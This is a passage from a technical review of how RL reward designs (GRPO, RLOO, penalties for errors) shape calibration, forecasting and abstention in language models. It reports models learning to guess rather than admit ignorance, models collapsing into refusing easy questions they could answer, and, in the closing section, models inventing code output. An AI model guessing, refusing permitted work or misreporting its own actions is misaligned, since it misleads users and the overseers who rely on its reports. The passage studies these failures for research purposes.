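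The earlier formula suggests why. When the stated confidence equals the success rate $p$, the expected RLCR reward is $p^2$, whose slope is $2p$. On a question the policy gets right 5% of the time, a small rise in the success rate therefore increases the expected reward by only a tenth as much as it would under a plain correctness reward. Adding a second accuracy term raises the slope at that point from 0.1 to 1.1.

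Dropping the division does not guarantee better forecasts. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, again without the division. The Brier loss rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main test, although it fell on a second benchmark. They suggest that training on fixed articles made the model less likely to search. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

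### A model that always said 50%

One result seems to contradict the prediction of extreme forecasts. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on resolved questions using GRPO with the division, and the models consistently settled on 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. The odds formula is also consistent with this result if the models could not tell the questions apart and about half of them resolved to yes, because training would then push forecasts towards neither 0% nor 100%. The thesis does not give the share of yes outcomes, so this explanation remains a guess.

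Levy had more success using market prices as the target. On 512 Polymarket questions, the average log score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the market's probabilities improved from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These runs also divided by the spread of the group's scores, and their success fits the derivation. Because a price is a fixed target, the scores have only one possible spread, and dividing by it cannot change which report is best.

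To isolate the effect of noise, Levy also trained a model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage. Some runs scored the model against the true percentage, and others against a random outcome that was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The model answered correctly about 75% of the time when trained on the true percentages and 65% when trained on random outcomes. It reached 67.5% when rewarded only for formatting, so training on random outcomes was usually worse than training with no information about the answer.

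Levy reads this as evidence that outcome noise is harmful. But the division would have pulled the reports in the random-outcome runs towards 0 or 100, away from the right answers, even with unlimited data. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says that leaving it in weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes.

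## Abstention and honest answers

A model can express uncertainty by declining to answer instead of stating a probability. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages this. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of $p$ and "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so guessing gives a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever $p > 0$.

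*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks encourage models to guess when they don't know the answer. Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. When admitting uncertainty earns nothing, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday scores better on average by guessing, since a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

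Changing the advantage formula does not remove the incentive to guess. If a group contains one lucky guess and seven abstentions, GRPO reinforces the guess. If the guess is wrong, all eight responses receive the same reward and the group produces no update, so guessing is never punished relative to abstaining.

Training with PPO can also make models refuse fewer unanswerable questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on problems that lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. None of the four trained models refused more than 8% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

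Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding refusals on them raised the refusal rate to between 73% and 90% for the three larger models. The smallest model still almost never refused. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 5 points on four benchmarks and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth, which had only 40 problems.

This teaches a model to recognise defective questions more than its own ignorance. Refusing a clearly answerable problem still earns 0, so a guess with little chance of being right is still worth making. The larger models also refused 70% to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues did not test how often the models refused answerable ones.

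### A penalty for errors sets a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Answering is then better than abstaining when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A confidence threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The paper by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each prompt, and they use the term "behavioural calibration" for a model answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

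*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of 1 using GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation. It compared a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-level reward that instead gives 0 for abstaining. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) were trained on questions from the factual benchmark CRAG, and a language model judged the answers. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over CRAG and three other benchmarks.

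| Model | Before training: right / wrong / abstained | Binary reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

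The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every row, but its accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than the binary reward's. The paper's main score, accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers, equals the average three-level reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. The fall in wrong answers does not depend on that score.

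Under the three-level reward, the group mean is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention therefore gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and a negative advantage when the reverse is true. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, abstention gets a positive advantage, although Wei and colleagues write that abstention is discouraged in every group with at least one right answer.

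Another experiment added a bonus for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The bonus improved results with the binary reward but slightly lowered the score with the three-level reward, perhaps because the list of failed questions became outdated as the policy learned.

### How group normalisation can erase the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can move the threshold when the penalty $\lambda$ is not 1. Suppose that every sampled response to a question either gives the same answer or abstains, that the answer is right on 60% of questions of this kind, and that $\lambda$ is 3. The threshold is 75%, so the policy should abstain. The table shows the average outcome when four of the eight responses answer and four abstain.

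| | Answer is right (60%) | Answer is wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering | +1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Mean-centred advantage of answering | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Group-normalised advantage of answering | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Mean-centring favours abstaining, as intended, but group normalisation favours answering. Each group contains only two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart they are. A wrong answer then counts against answering as much as a right one counts in its favour, so the threshold moves to 50% whatever the value of $\lambda$. When the penalty is small, this makes the policy abstain too often. With $\lambda=1/3$, it should answer when it is more than 25% confident, but the threshold is still 50%.

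As in the overconfidence derivation for stated probabilities, this happens because the divisor depends on whether the shared answer is right. The effect is weaker if the sampled answers differ, because one group can then contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The division scales all their rewards by the same number, so the penalty for an error is still three times the reward for a right answer. The division removes the size of the penalty only in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

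The next table extends the illustration to answers that each have an independent 60% chance of being right, and gives the average advantage of an answering response.

| Responses that answer, out of 8 | Mean-centred | Group-normalised, same answer | Group-normalised, independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.53 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| 2 | −0.45 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| 7 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.03 |

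When answers are independent, group normalisation discourages answering if many responses in a group contain an answer, but encourages it if only one does. These effects balance when the policy answers about 28% of the time. Mean-centring would keep pushing the rate towards zero.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive this pattern for independent answers. When only one of the $K$ responses in a group answers and the rest abstain, that answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{K-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{K-1}$ if it is wrong, regardless of $\lambda$. They show that the switch between the two regimes occurs at an answer rate of roughly $1/K$. Group size therefore determines how often the policy answers questions on which its chance of being right is between 50% and the intended threshold.

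One test trained only four parameters, which set the probability of answering, on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When answers were rare, the expected update was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The answer rate at which this changed fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4. The experiments that trained whole models used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so they do not test whether that division removes the penalty's effect.

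An ablation by Wei and colleagues, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents, provides an indirect test on a whole model. They varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Group normalisation removes shifts and changes of scale, so a reward of 0.5 for abstaining gives the same advantages as a reward of 0 with $\lambda=3$.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Intended threshold | Right / wrong / abstained |
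|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 |

Abstention rose with the intended threshold across the three runs, so the division did not completely erase the penalty. If it had, the runs would have differed only by chance. Enough groups must have contained both right and wrong answers to preserve part of the penalty, but it is unclear how much was lost without matching runs that omit the division. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

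### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward for abstaining ignores how difficult each question is. They estimate difficulty from the share $\hat p$ of attempted answers in the group that are right, and set the reward for abstaining to $1-2\hat p$. But with rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward for answering is $2\hat p-1$, so abstaining is still better only when $\hat p$ is below 50%. Their formula just strengthens the incentives to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it.

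Changing the abstention reward inside GRPO shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the other responses. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining reduces the advantage of the rare correct answers. In a 20-step run, changing the reward this way gave 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the fixed three-level reward. Abstention F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified, rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

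TIAR therefore applies GRPO's usual normalisation first, including the division, and then adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. It achieved a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but each setting had only one training run. Abstention and accuracy both collapsed when the correction was multiplied by 0.3, but not when it was applied in full, so differences between runs may be large.

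*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses GRPO to train models that search for information. It rewards refusals more on questions with a lower estimated success rate $p$, and a "courage" factor scales this estimate. It then subtracts a penalty that varies from batch to batch to keep the policy from refusing too often. Without the factor and the penalty, the expected reward is $p$ for answering and $1-p$ for refusing, which again puts the threshold at 50%.

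### When training misses the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the proposal to state the threshold $t$ in the prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems, drawing $t$ at random between 0 and 1 for each training example and penalising errors by $t/(1-t)$. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with $t$, and it refused too often at $t=0$, where abstaining has no benefit.

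They attribute the failure to noise from constantly changing thresholds. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, if they kept it. It would cancel out the size of the penalty, so the stated threshold would affect the advantages only in groups with both right and wrong answers. Without the division, a few wrong answers could dominate a batch, because the penalty is 99 at $t=0.99$. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the same threshold but stay within a fixed range.

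Wu and colleagues use this bounded version to turn abstention into stated confidence. The model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and the scoring program counts it as abstaining at every threshold above $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward over all thresholds is

$$2qc-q^2=c-(q-c)^2,$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues. A user can then choose a threshold after training. The output of PPO's value model at the end of a response also proved to be a strong estimate of confidence, without the model having to state one.

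Che and colleagues found a more severe failure that can occur without group normalisation. They used RLOO and a penalty of 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. Of the training questions, 80% were hard, with a 15% to 35% chance of a right answer, and 20% were easy, with at least a 90% chance. The expected reward for answering is about −3.1 at a 25% chance of success and +0.7 at 95%, so the hard questions pushed the model towards refusing much more strongly than the easy ones pushed it towards answering. Because all questions share the model's parameters, the push towards refusing affected the easy questions too.

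On 500 separate easy questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three seeds. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. If the policy answers with probability $a$, and $v$ is the log-odds of answering, now and $v_0$ before training, then the push on $v$ for a single question is

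$$a(1-a)\big[p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward term and the penalty term, so once the model rarely answers, the incentive to resume answering is as weak as the incentive to abstain. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Average reward can rise from negative values towards zero throughout such a collapse, so the reward curve resembles that of successful training.

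The experiment's design favoured this result because the researchers built the mixture so that answering every question would lose reward on average, and because they reduced refusal to a choice between two tokens at the start of the response. They did not test refusals in free text. TruthRL's models did not collapse, perhaps because its penalty was only 1 and its data included enough questions the models could answer.

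Like Wu and colleagues, they propose requiring an answer during training and applying the threshold afterwards. They trained a small added component to estimate the chance of being right, using a Brier term, and gave correctness twice the weight of that term. The share of easy questions above the threshold then rose from 47% to about 80% in the smaller model. They did not test confidence that the model states in words.

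### What these experiments count as honesty

The experiments above measured accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) and whether models admit uncertainty, but none measured whether models report their own conduct truthfully. TruthRL's "truthfulness" score, for instance, counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model admits uncertainty when it abstains, or states low confidence, on questions it would probably get wrong. It reports its own conduct truthfully when, for example, it discloses that it guessed, copied a hint or never ran the code it describes.

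A refusal can be misleading when the model could have answered correctly. The collapsed models of Che and colleagues made almost no errors because they declined questions that they could answer correctly more than 90% of the time. If every abstention gets the same reward, these refusals score the same as refusals where the model does not know the answer.

A reward based on the final answer also doesn't depend on whether the model describes its work truthfully. A correct response that includes made-up code output, like the output that models invented in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, gets the same advantage as an honest correct one. To reward the honest response more, the verifier would need a record of what the model did, such as a log of its tool calls.
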